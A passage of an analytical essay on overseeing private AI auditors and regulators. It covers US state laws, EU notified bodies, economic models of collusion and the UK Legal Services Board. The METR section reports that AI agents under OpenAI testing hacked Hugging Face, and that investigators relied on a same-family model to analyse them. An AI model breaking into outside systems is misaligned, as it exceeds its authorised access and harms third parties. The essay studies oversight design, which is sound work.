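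An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the auditor can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

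The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in applications, audit reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably casts doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence;
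- lapses in cybersecurity.

The competence clause is broad enough to cover an auditor that approves a dangerous system, but the agency would have to find out first. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and lists changes to its governance, funding or application details. The report need not disclose how many systems the IVO assessed, how many failed, or whether any that passed went on to cause harm, so an IVO could approve every system it assessed and still file excellent reports every year. The Act also does not require the agency to reread audit files or repeat an audit.

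No company has to hire an IVO. The main legal incentive to hire one is that if somebody sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the Act counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. In the earliest version summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and they could have certified AI models and later decertified them. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later draft gave the upper tier of oversight to a new state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee,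 the commission would have published minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for best practice. The final Act omits the certificates, the presumption and the commission.

California therefore kept state approval of the private body, the threat of losing that approval, and payment by the client. It left out most of what would make a regulatory market regulate anyone:

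- outcomes set by the government;
- a duty on firms to buy the service;
- the private regulator's power to impose requirements;
- government measurement of each regulator's results;
- protections for competition, such as limits on market share.

An IVO is closer to an accredited consultant than to a frontline regulator, because a developer that dislikes its IVO's findings can end the contract without hiring another. There is a case for starting with a voluntary system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, so a state that made such tests compulsory now might lock in bad ones. But the Act also doesn't set up a way for California to learn which IVOs are good at their work.

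### A registry in California and a compulsory audit in Illinois

AB 1405, signed on the same day, applies to a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of the AI controls a company needs to comply with California law must first join a public registry. To join, an auditor lists its certifications, explains the standards it uses and describes itself in no more than 500 words, but does not have to pass a test of competence.

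The Act does regulate auditors' conduct. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant post at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with that company during the audit. An earlier draft would have extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, but the final Act does not, so an auditor could start negotiating as soon as the audit ends.

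Removal from the registry begins with a complaint, which any member of the public can submit through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate. Before removing an auditor, it must give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

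Complaints are a poor way to discover lenient audits, because the company that receives the report has no reason to object to an easy pass. The auditor's employees are better placed to know, and the Act forbids retaliation against those who report misconduct. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. An agency with enough money could use those files for back-checks, although the Act does not require any. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier draft of the Act would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

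Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, a duty that California left out, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin on 1 January 2028. The threshold is annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

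A developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, though it can impose security rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer with a vague plan might therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding plan.

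The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, has the same payment rule as SB 813 and forbids the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. It also requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in the safety of advanced models. However, the developer picks the auditor and doesn't need a state body's approval. Developers could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a California IVO, which would give IVOs customers that California's own law does not.

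### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Europe has much longer experience of overseeing private certifiers. Under many EU product laws, including the AI Act, a manufacturer pays a notified body to certify its product. Most notified bodies are private organisations. A national notifying authority approves and monitors them, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their status. If the European Commission doubts a notified body's competence, it can investigate and ask the member state to act. If the state does not, the AI Act lets the Commission suspend or withdraw the body's status itself. The Commission has less power over a market surveillance authority that neglects its work.

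The AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk AI systems assess their own systems without using a notified body. The main exceptions are certain biometric systems and products that already needed an outside certificate. Medical software such as a triage tool will often need one under EU medical-device law. Oversight by notified bodies has already failed badly for medical devices in Europe.

For years, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It announced all eight of its visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical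 gel for the number of implants it sold. By the time French government inspectors exposed the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland said that it was a victim of the fraud and had done what the law required. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely accepted that reading of the law. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records unless evidence suggested that a device might not comply. French courts later still found the company negligent. The case is an example of the illusory assurance that Michael Power had warned about.

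In 2013 the EU changed both tiers of oversight. It told notified bodies to make unannounced visits, and it introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body together with its national authority. This meant a lenient authority could no longer approve a notified body without outside experts taking part. Over the next few years, the number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to about 60, as some lost their status and others gave it up.

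A stricter medical-device law followed in 2017, and every notified body had to apply again. When that law took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new law, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. The EU feared that hospitals would run short of devices, so in 2023 it gave manufacturers of existing products until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates. The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50.

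The joint assessments probably did remove some weak certifiers, since the fall began before the stricter law arrived. It is harder to judge how much they contributed to the later delays, because the 2017 law also required more clinical evidence from manufacturers, which would have slowed certification anyway. For AI, a strict upper tier could leave too few auditors just as a law makes audits compulsory. The AI Act's rules for notified bodies do not include the joint assessments, so authorities in different countries could again apply different standards when they approve these bodies.

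### Who should pay the auditor?

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees. Regulatory markets, the American laws and the AI Act also let the company being audited choose its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

Forbidding fees that depend on the result, as SB 813 does, solves only part of this problem, because next year's contract can still depend on this year's result. The pressure is greatest when an auditor has few clients. An auditor with two large AI developers as clients could lose half its income by giving one of them a failing result. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, because the banks that issued securities paid for the ratings. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a board would assign rating agencies to some securities, but the SEC never adopted it. In a later trial in India,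 factory auditors reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that included random assignment and payment from a central fund.

Liability insurance is another way to change who pays. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that AI developers should face strict liability for certain harms and be required to insure against them. An insurer that must pay for accidents wants an accurate inspection, and it can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, set an encouraging precedent by sending its own inspectors to examine the boilers it insured.

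AI is a harder case. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The worst catastrophes could cost more than any insurer could pay, so an insurer has little reason to worry about losses beyond its own bankruptcy. An insurer also cares only about harm that leads to a successful claim. If a triage tool ranks elderly patients too low, their families may never learn that software was involved, and so may never file a claim.

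Supporters of private verifiers reply that oversight can offset the conflict of interest. Hadfield and Clark point out that government regulators can also be captured through lobbying, shared professional networks and dependence on information from industry. In their model, a government would oversee perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that win clients by cheating. Fees from clients would also make the system less dependent on public budgets, which politicians can cut.

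The reply is reasonable if the government measures results and is willing to revoke licences. It is a much weaker defence of SB 813, which gives the agency little information about results. Rival auditors may not provide that information either, because the Act does not give them access to each other's work.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed that an auditor can depend on a company without charging it a fee. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

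METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth. The team needed so much because it had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those agents as often unreliable. Stan (2026) writes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the team used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned this reliance could weaken the investigation.

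OpenAI's control over access probably mattered more than the credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR explained in a footnote that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies. It knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and it said this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions, and there is no sign that they were wrong. OpenAI also invited the team back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps.

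SB 813's payment rule would not have prevented any of this, because the credits did not depend on what METR found. A legal right of access like the one in Illinois would help more, since it makes an auditor less dependent on a company's goodwill. But the Illinois audit covers compliance with a company's safety framework and does not give outsiders a general right to investigate an incident.

### The constitutional limit in the United States

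A federal version of regulatory markets would face a constitutional problem, because the private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, Congress may use private bodies to help regulate an industry only if they stay subordinate to a public agency. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

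Recent cases have tested how much control the agency needs. A 2020 act of Congress gave the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the rules but could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the Act. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that this left the private body in charge. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the rules as it saw fit.

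Appeals courts then disagreed about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit in 2023 and the Eighth in 2024 sided with the amended law. The Fifth Circuit accepted the new rule-making arrangement in 2024 but rejected the enforcement powers, because the Authority could investigate, search and penalise people before the FTC had a say. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' rulings and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case it had just upheld a telephone subsidy fund with a private administrator, because the administrator advises the Federal Communications Commission, which makes the decisions.

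The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC, lost part of a similar case after it tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington, DC, blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm would probably have gone out of business before the review was finished. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceedings continue, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

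California's IVOs are unlikely to run into this doctrine. It limits Congress, although states have their own rules on delegation. An IVO also cannot compel a developer to do anything. In Illinois, the auditor writes a report and the Attorney General decides whether to seek a penalty. A federal private regulator with the power to bar an AI model from sale would be much closer to FINRA's position. The agency overseeing it would need the legal power to overrule it and enough expert staff to review its decisions, at least those imposing the most severe penalties, before they took effect.

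## When does checking the checker work in theory?

An overseer with the legal power to overrule a regulator, and enough experts to do it well, may still find nothing if the regulator and the firm both want it to find nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly with companies, auditors and tax inspectors in mind. Their models are simple, but they show what an overseer needs before it can change a regulator's behaviour.

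### A principal, a supervisor and an agent

The standard model comes from Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. A principal wants something done but cannot see how well the agent does it, so she hires a supervisor to look. For the hospital triage tool, the principal is the government acting for patients, the supervisor is the health regulator, and the agent is the vendor that makes the tool. They interact in four steps:

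1. The regulator inspects the tool. Sometimes it finds proof of a fault, and sometimes it finds nothing even though the tool is faulty.
2. If it has proof, the vendor can offer it something in exchange for silence.
3. The regulator reports to the government. It can hide proof but cannot invent it.
4. The government rewards or penalises both of them according to the report.

Suppose withdrawing the tool would cost the vendor 10. The vendor would pay the regulator up to 10 to stay silent about a fault. The government can outbid the vendor by paying the regulator 10 for every proven fault, but that is expensive. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme and point out that the supervisor (here, the regulator) ends up with everything the principal (the government) hoped to recover.

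Favours usually cost the giver more than they are worth to the receiver, so the government can keep an inspector honest for less than the vendor would spend on a favour. If the vendor has to spend 10 to create a job that an inspector values at 6, a reward slightly above 6 is enough. Bans on gifts, and waiting periods before inspectors can join the industry, therefore reduce the reward needed to keep inspectors honest, even if they don't stop every favour.

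A regulator can also agree not to collect evidence in the first place, so an overseer that searches its files for suppressed evidence would find none. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of agreement to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. Thorough testing of an AI system often meets neither condition.

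### What a second monitor adds

In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarree (1993) model a principal who can use two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, while external auditors cost money but never collude. The best contract may be to rely on the internal auditor and send an external one at random. A two-tier system works the same way, with the frontline regulator as the internal auditor and the overseer's back-checks as the external audits.

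They also found that punishing the manager more heavily can backfire, because it raises the bribe he is willing to pay. If the fine for a faulty triage tool rises from 10 to 50, the vendor would pay up to 50 to keep the regulator quiet, instead of up to 10. Large fines for AI companies are therefore a reason to watch their regulators more closely.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) dropped the convenient assumption that an external auditor never colludes, and asked whether two corruptible supervisors could keep each other honest. The supervisors can, if the principal sends both at once and their reports can expose each other. For example, a vendor with 10 to lose can offer two inspectors at most 5 each if it has to bribe both. If an inspector loses 6 when he lies and his colleague tells the truth, and gains 6 when he tells the truth and his colleague lies, each does better by telling the truth,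 whatever he expects the other to do.

Sending two inspectors everywhere is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée considered sending the second only some of the time. A harsher penalty doesn't make up for the rarer visits if inspectors don't know whether they are the first or the second to visit. If each expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be penalized, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. For example, suppose the second inspector visits 30% of the time and earns 9 for exposing the first. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a bribe of about 2.1 would be enough to buy each inspector, and the vendor could afford about 7.7.

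Their remedy is to tell some of the second inspectors that they are second. An inspector who knows this and finds a fault also knows that a colleague has hidden it. He can collect 9 for certain by reporting it, so the vendor must offer him at least 9 to stay silent, on top of the bribe it has already paid the first inspector. If the principal tells half of the second inspectors, a penalty of about 48 makes bribery unprofitable for the vendor. An overseer could copy this by telling some back-checkers that the regulator has already passed the tool and giving them credit for overturning that decision.

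The result depends on conditions that real regulators may not meet. The inspectors must have hard evidence and no way to talk to each other. Kofman and Lawarrée also accept that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated, and an overseer and a regulator are usually permanent bodies whose staff meet often.

Another option is to split the regulator's work. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can reduce each one's scope for harmful favours. One body might hold the triage tool's test results while another holds reports of patients it ranked wrongly. Neither could promise the vendor that the fault would stay hidden, so either one's silence would be worth less to the vendor. This supports adding a second tier, but it is also an alternative to one, because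 the two bodies could be equals, with neither assessing the other. The drawback is that a regulator with half the information may make worse decisions.

### A regulator that finds leniency worthwhile

Most leniency involves no bribe. A health regulator that is lenient with a vendor avoids a legal dispute and saves its staff some work. Suppose these benefits are worth 10, and the regulator would lose 100 in reputation and funding if someone exposed its leniency. Strictness is in the regulator's interest only if the chance of exposure is at least 10%, because at 10% the expected loss from leniency equals the benefit.

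The regulator's leniency is exposed only if the overseer re-checks the case (a 30% chance), detects the leniency (50%) and is willing to act on it (50%). The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The regulator's expected loss is 7.5, less than its gain of 10, so it stays lenient. The government pays for a second tier that doesn't change the regulator's decision, even though every stage looks respectable.

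Any one of five changes would bring the regulator to the point where strictness pays:

| What changes | Now | Needed | How to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases re-checked | 30% | 40% | A third more re-checks every year |
| Chance that a re-check detects leniency | 50% | 67% | Better engineers, or more time on each case |
| Chance that the overseer acts | 50% | 67% | A rule that commits it in advance |
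| Regulator's loss if exposed | 100 | 134 | Heavier sanctions |
| Regulator's gain from leniency | 10 | 7.5 | A secure legal budget, limits on jobs in industry |

The cheapest option is probably to make the overseer more willing to act. Suppose the regulator approves 1,000 tools a year and each re-check costs £2,000. Increasing re-checks from 300 to 400 would cost another £200,000 a year. A rule requiring the overseer to publish every failed re-check within 30 days would cost very little to run. If the rule raised the chance of action to 90%, the chance of exposure with 300 re-checks would be 13.5%. The overseer could then cut its re-checks to 230, saving £140,000 a year, and still keep the chance of exposure above 10%.

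This assumes the rule changes nothing else. An overseer that hesitates to act usually has a reason, such as that no other body could replace the regulator. The overseer's staff might respond to compulsory publication by finding fewer faults. If detection fell below 37%, the chance of exposure would drop below 10% again.

Heavier sanctions make this problem worse, although they look even cheaper. If the loss doubles to 200 and the overseer becomes so reluctant to impose it that the chance of action falls to 20%, the regulator's expected loss falls from 7.5 to 6. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) studied a related case, in which the principal cannot commit in advance to auditing. They found that an auditor can be totally useless if its independence is fairly easy to compromise, and that even very stiff sanctions for fraud do not then make auditing worthwhile.

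The example covers one decision, and a habit of leniency is harder to deter. If exposure costs the regulator 100 however many lenient decisions come to light, then a regulator that is lenient 20 times gains 200 and can lose at most 100. The sanction has to grow with the number of lenient decisions, so the overseer has to find out how many there were.

The arithmetic also doesn't apply to a regulator whose staff cannot interpret a triage tool's error rates. Its leniency comes from a lack of expertise rather than choice, so a threat will not make it strict, though it might persuade the regulator to hire someone who can interpret them. Until then, the second tier can help only by finding the regulator's mistakes and having them corrected, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well it detects them.

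### Why the overseer's errors must be independent

The 50% chance of detection applies only to faults that the regulator missed or hid. The overseer's success rate on all faults will normally be higher, because they include many easy ones that the regulator has already dealt with.

Suppose the regulator misses 20% of faulty tools and the overseer, working alone, would also miss 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the overseer relies only on the regulator's reports, it misses whatever the regulator missed, and the figure stays at 20%. Most real cases fall in between. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both miss 12%.

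This can happen without any dishonesty, as with the triage tool. An elderly woman with an unusual heart attack gets a low ranking, waits for hours, goes home and dies two days later. The hospital's records show a low-priority patient who left without treatment, so the ranking looks correct. The regulator calculates the tool's error rate from those records. The overseer repeats the calculation, gets the same low rate and praises the regulator's accuracy. To find the fault, the overseer would have to match the triage records against death certificates and later admissions to other hospitals.

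More re-checking does not solve this. If shared data reduce the chance of detection to 10%, and the overseer acts half the time, re-checking every case gives only a 5% chance of exposure. Re-checking fewer cases with fresh evidence would be better. Even a fairly weak test that finds 30% of what the regulator missed is more useful than an expert reading of the regulator's files that finds 10%.

Shared errors can also come from sources other than data. Former inspectors may have learned the same habits as the inspectors they assess. Two bodies may use the same benchmark or have the same AI model read their documents, as when METR relied on a model from the same family to analyze OpenAI's agents. Rules about fees and shareholdings don't address these problems, since an overseer can be financially independent and still make the regulator's mistakes.

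The economic models mostly leave out the possibility that inspectors can't determine the truth. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, inspectors always observe the truth but may not report it. This is a reasonable simplification for tax inspectors with a ledger in front of them, but much less so for AI, where honest experts can disagree about whether a system is safe.

### Do audits drift towards paperwork?

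Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave a reason to expect that overseers will usually choose the weaker kind of check. His book *The Audit Society* describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, spreading from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management.

Observing an organisation's work is expensive, and auditors often lack the expertise to judge it, so they check the organisation's controls instead. Power called this the "control of control". The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever auditors can check, so it writes procedures, keeps minutes and appoints people to maintain them. In the triage case, the regulator would produce an inspection manual and a record that staff had followed it.

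Power expected auditing to have one of two results. In "decoupling", the paperwork satisfies the auditors while the real work goes on as before. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work, and people begin to value what auditors can measure over what they used to think important. Failures seldom discredit auditing, because the usual response to a scandal is to blame the particular auditor and demand more audits.

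This account is plausible but has weaknesses. If two nearly opposite results, an audit that changes nothing and an audit that changes a lot, both support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it. Power also did not supply the systematic evidence that Hood and Scott found missing, such as a comparison of audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. The uneven gains that Sharon Gilad found from regulating firms' internal systems would also be surprising if such checks were mostly ritual.

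Checking procedures is also sometimes right, because very rare harms, such as biological attacks, leave too few results to grade. The drift is not inevitable, since financial auditors still count stock in warehouses and write to customers to confirm debts. An overseer can reserve part of its budget for re-testing actual products, although Power's argument suggests this part would be tempting to cut.

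### Who watches the overseer?

If a regulator needs an overseer because it might be lazy or corrupt, the overseer seems to need one too, and so on without end. Leonid Hurwicz devoted his 2007 Nobel lecture in economics to this problem and took its title from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians.

One of Hurwicz's answers was to arrange the monitors in a circle. With three parties, B monitors A, C checks B's monitoring, and A checks C's, so everyone is watched. This requires that the three do not collude, which Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, considers doubtful, partly because each monitor has some indirect control over the one who watches it. A regulator that could help punish its overseer could offer to hold back in return for lenient oversight. Hurwicz also considered that the chain could end at a guardian whose ethical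 standards are high enough that nobody needs to guard it.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed testing the monitor with violations that the principal plants in secret. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and employs Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. Bob has no reason to count if he earns a flat wage, and a bonus for finding a mismatch would give him a reason to invent one. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports a match. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

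Rahman also worked out how large the payments must be. Suppose checking costs the monitor 1 and the principal plants a violation 10% of the time. She pays him 10 for reporting a planted violation and 1.11 for correctly reporting that there was none. If he checks, he earns 2 on average (0.1 × 10 plus 0.9 × 1.11), which leaves him 1 after the cost of checking. If he always gives the same answer without checking, he also earns 1 on average, so slightly higher payments make checking the better option. If she plants violations only 1% of the time, the reward for finding one has to rise to 100.

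Governments already use versions of this. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and a unit of the Government Accountability Office, which smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. An overseer of AI regulators could arrange for a cooperative vendor to submit a triage tool with a known fault and see whether the regulator found it. The tool would never need to be used on patients. The test would also be unusually independent, because the overseer would know the right answer without asking the regulator.

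The method needs several things to hold:

- The plants must stay secret. If the vendor warns the regulator, the test is worthless, and Rahman says plainly that his contract does not survive this kind of collusion.
- The principal must keep her promise to pay. Ann could save Bob's wage by lying about whether she took the money.
- Rewards and penalties must be large enough, especially if plants are rare. Public bodies seldom pay their inspectors large bonuses.
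- The planted faults must resemble real ones. A regulator could become very good at finding the faults that overseers like to plant and still miss new ones.

Rahman also had an answer to the regress. Suppose a monitor departs from his instructions in a way that nobody could detect from the pattern of his reports. He must then still report workers' misconduct as often as before, or the difference would show. Such shirking does not harm the monitoring, so nobody needs to be hired to prevent it.

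Strulovici reached a much bleaker conclusion by allowing each monitor to make a deal with the one it watches. Suppose an overseer catches a regulator making a false accusation, for which the penalty is 50. The regulator would pay up to 50 for silence, so the overseer's reward for reporting it must be at least 50. But a reward that large tempts the overseer to accuse regulators without investigating. Someone must threaten the overseer with a still larger penalty, and that person needs a still larger reward for refusing the overseer's bribes. Strulovici proved that if investigations sometimes fail, the rewards have to grow without limit, so limited rewards can't keep the monitors honest. Ending the chain early doesn't help, because the last monitor has nobody to fear and dishonesty then spreads back down the chain.

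The proof assumes that monitors have no ethical motives at all and that every neighbouring pair can strike a corrupt bargain. Few real institutions are that bad, and Strulovici interprets the result as showing that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. The external auditor in Kofman and Lawarree's model, who never colludes, plays that role. This suggests that recruitment deserves as much attention as penalties when designing a second tier, and that adding a third tier is unlikely to fix a second one whose staff would accept favours.

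### Giving the regulator's powers to outsiders

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different remedy for capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They noticed that the conditions that help a regulator and a firm cooperate, such as long acquaintance and freedom to bargain, also help the firm capture the regulator. Rotating staff and removing their discretion would reduce capture but also destroy useful cooperation. Their solution, "tripartism", keeps the relationship and adds a public interest group to it.

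The group would have access to all the regulator's information. It would take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A heart-disease charity, for instance, could read the triage tool's test results, object to a lenient settlement and take the vendor to court if the regulator would not.

Tripartism avoids the main weakness in the worked example, which is the need for a willing overseer, because the charity can act without one. Even if the charity had only a 3% chance of exposing the regulator's leniency, independently of the overseer's 7.5%, the combined chance would be about 10.3%, just enough to make strictness worthwhile. The charity might also know things that neither public body does, since its members include the families of patients whom the hospital sent home.

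A firm could capture the charity too, perhaps with a donation. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to make the role contestable, so that a rival group could expose a captured one and take its place. This works if there are rivals. Many countries have several active environmental groups, but far fewer groups could interpret a triage tool's error rates, and those that can may depend on AI companies for money or access to models. In *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled a similar situation, in which a regulator may side with industry and advocacy groups can change its proposed rules at a public hearing. In their model, the best mandate for the regulator depended partly on how effective those groups were.

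A group can also be too zealous and block a sensible settlement because conflict helps it raise money. Firms would worry about trade secrets, and the most capable AI models give a stronger reason for secrecy, because a full test report might reveal how to misuse the model. An overseer can read such a report in private. A government could vet a few groups and bind them to confidentiality, but it would then be choosing its regulator's critics, and fewer rivals could replace a group that a firm had captured.

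## Did the overseer of legal regulators catch their failures?

The Legal Services Board (LSB) has overseen the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales since 2010, so there is a long record of its ratings to compare with later events. It had given the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) mostly good ratings by October 2023, when the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed with tens of millions of pounds of clients' money missing, and it published another good rating of the SRA four months later.

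### Why England and Wales chose two tiers

In the early 2000s the Law Society both represented solicitors and regulated them, and it was often slow to deal with clients' complaints. In 2003 the government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the regulation of lawyers. He compared two main models. In one, a new regulator would take over all regulation from the professional bodies. In the other, those bodies would keep regulating their members under a new oversight board.

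A single regulator would have been clearly independent of lawyers and could have applied consistent rules. Clementi worried that it might become bureaucratic and remote from practitioners, who might then feel less responsible for their profession's standards. In December 2004 he recommended the oversight board, provided that each professional body separated its regulatory work from its work for its members. Parliament adopted this design in the Legal Services Act 2007. The SRA now regulates solicitors, but the Law Society is still legally the "approved regulator", so the LSB addresses its formal orders to the Law Society.

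The design keeps regulation close to the profession to draw on its expertise, so it depends heavily on the overseer to notice when a regulator fails.

### What the LSB can do to a regulator

In a statement of 6 May 2026, the Legal Services Board (2026) set out its six formal powers, from mildest to most severe.

| Power | What the LSB can do | Use against the SRA |
|---|---|---|
| Performance targets | Require improvement in a specific area and measure it | March 2026, over SSB Group |
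| Directions | Order the regulator to take specific steps | May 2025, over Axiom Ince |
| Public censure | Publish a formal criticism | March 2026, over SSB Group |
| Financial penalty | Fine the regulator up to 5% of its annual income from regulation | None |
| Intervention direction | Take over some of the regulator's functions, or give them to someone else | None |
| Cancellation | End the regulator's legal status | None |

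The LSB can also demand information and documents. Its policy is to try to resolve problems informally first, unless they are particularly serious or widespread. Before it gives directions, it must send a warning notice, consider the regulator's reply and take advice from the Lord Chancellor, the Lady Chief Justice, the competition authority and a consumer panel.

The three unused powers would be awkward to use against the SRA. Solicitors fund the SRA through their fees, so they would probably end up paying any fine. The LSB has budgeted for 46.5 full-time staff in 2026–27, so it could hardly run the SRA itself. Cancellation would leave most of the country's lawyers without a regulator until someone set up a new one. The LSB also has no say over who sits on the SRA's board.

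### Good ratings on paper

Until 2022 the LSB judged regulators against 27 outcomes. One that the SRA had failed to meet concerned how it monitored the people it regulated. According to Legal Futures' *SRA and CLC given clean bill of regulatory health*, the SRA met it in 2020 by deciding to change its rules for courtroom advocates and giving the LSB a detailed plan for the changes. A plan is weak evidence of monitoring. The SRA again met every outcome the following year.

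The LSB then designed a system that relied even more on what regulators told it. In *Regulatory Performance Framework Review*, a paper for the LSB's board, Fowlis, Gilsenan and Noble (2022) explained that the new ratings would measure the assurance a regulator had provided "rather than its performance". A green rating would mean that the SRA had convinced the LSB it was doing well. An earlier LSB paper had proposed asking a well-led regulator for no more material than its own board already had.

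The LSB did this to spare good regulators some paperwork and to encourage regulators' boards to take more responsibility. In February 2023 its chair, Helen Phillips, wrote to the SRA suggesting that each regulator map its own evidence against the LSB's 20 characteristics of an effective regulator. Ideally, she wrote in the Legal Services Board's *Providing assurance under the LSB's new regulatory performance framework* (2023), this exercise would make any further information unnecessary, although she doubted it would fully achieve that.

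The Law Society and the Bar Council had warned that the LSB would become less proactive. New Law Journal's *Legal Services Board* (2022) quoted the Law Society's president, Lubna Shuja, criticising the "emphasis on self-reporting". Fowlis and colleagues pointed out in reply that the LSB could still ask for more information and carry out targeted reviews. However, someone at the LSB had to suspect a problem before it would do either.

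The SRA's ratings over the next year show how such a system can go wrong:

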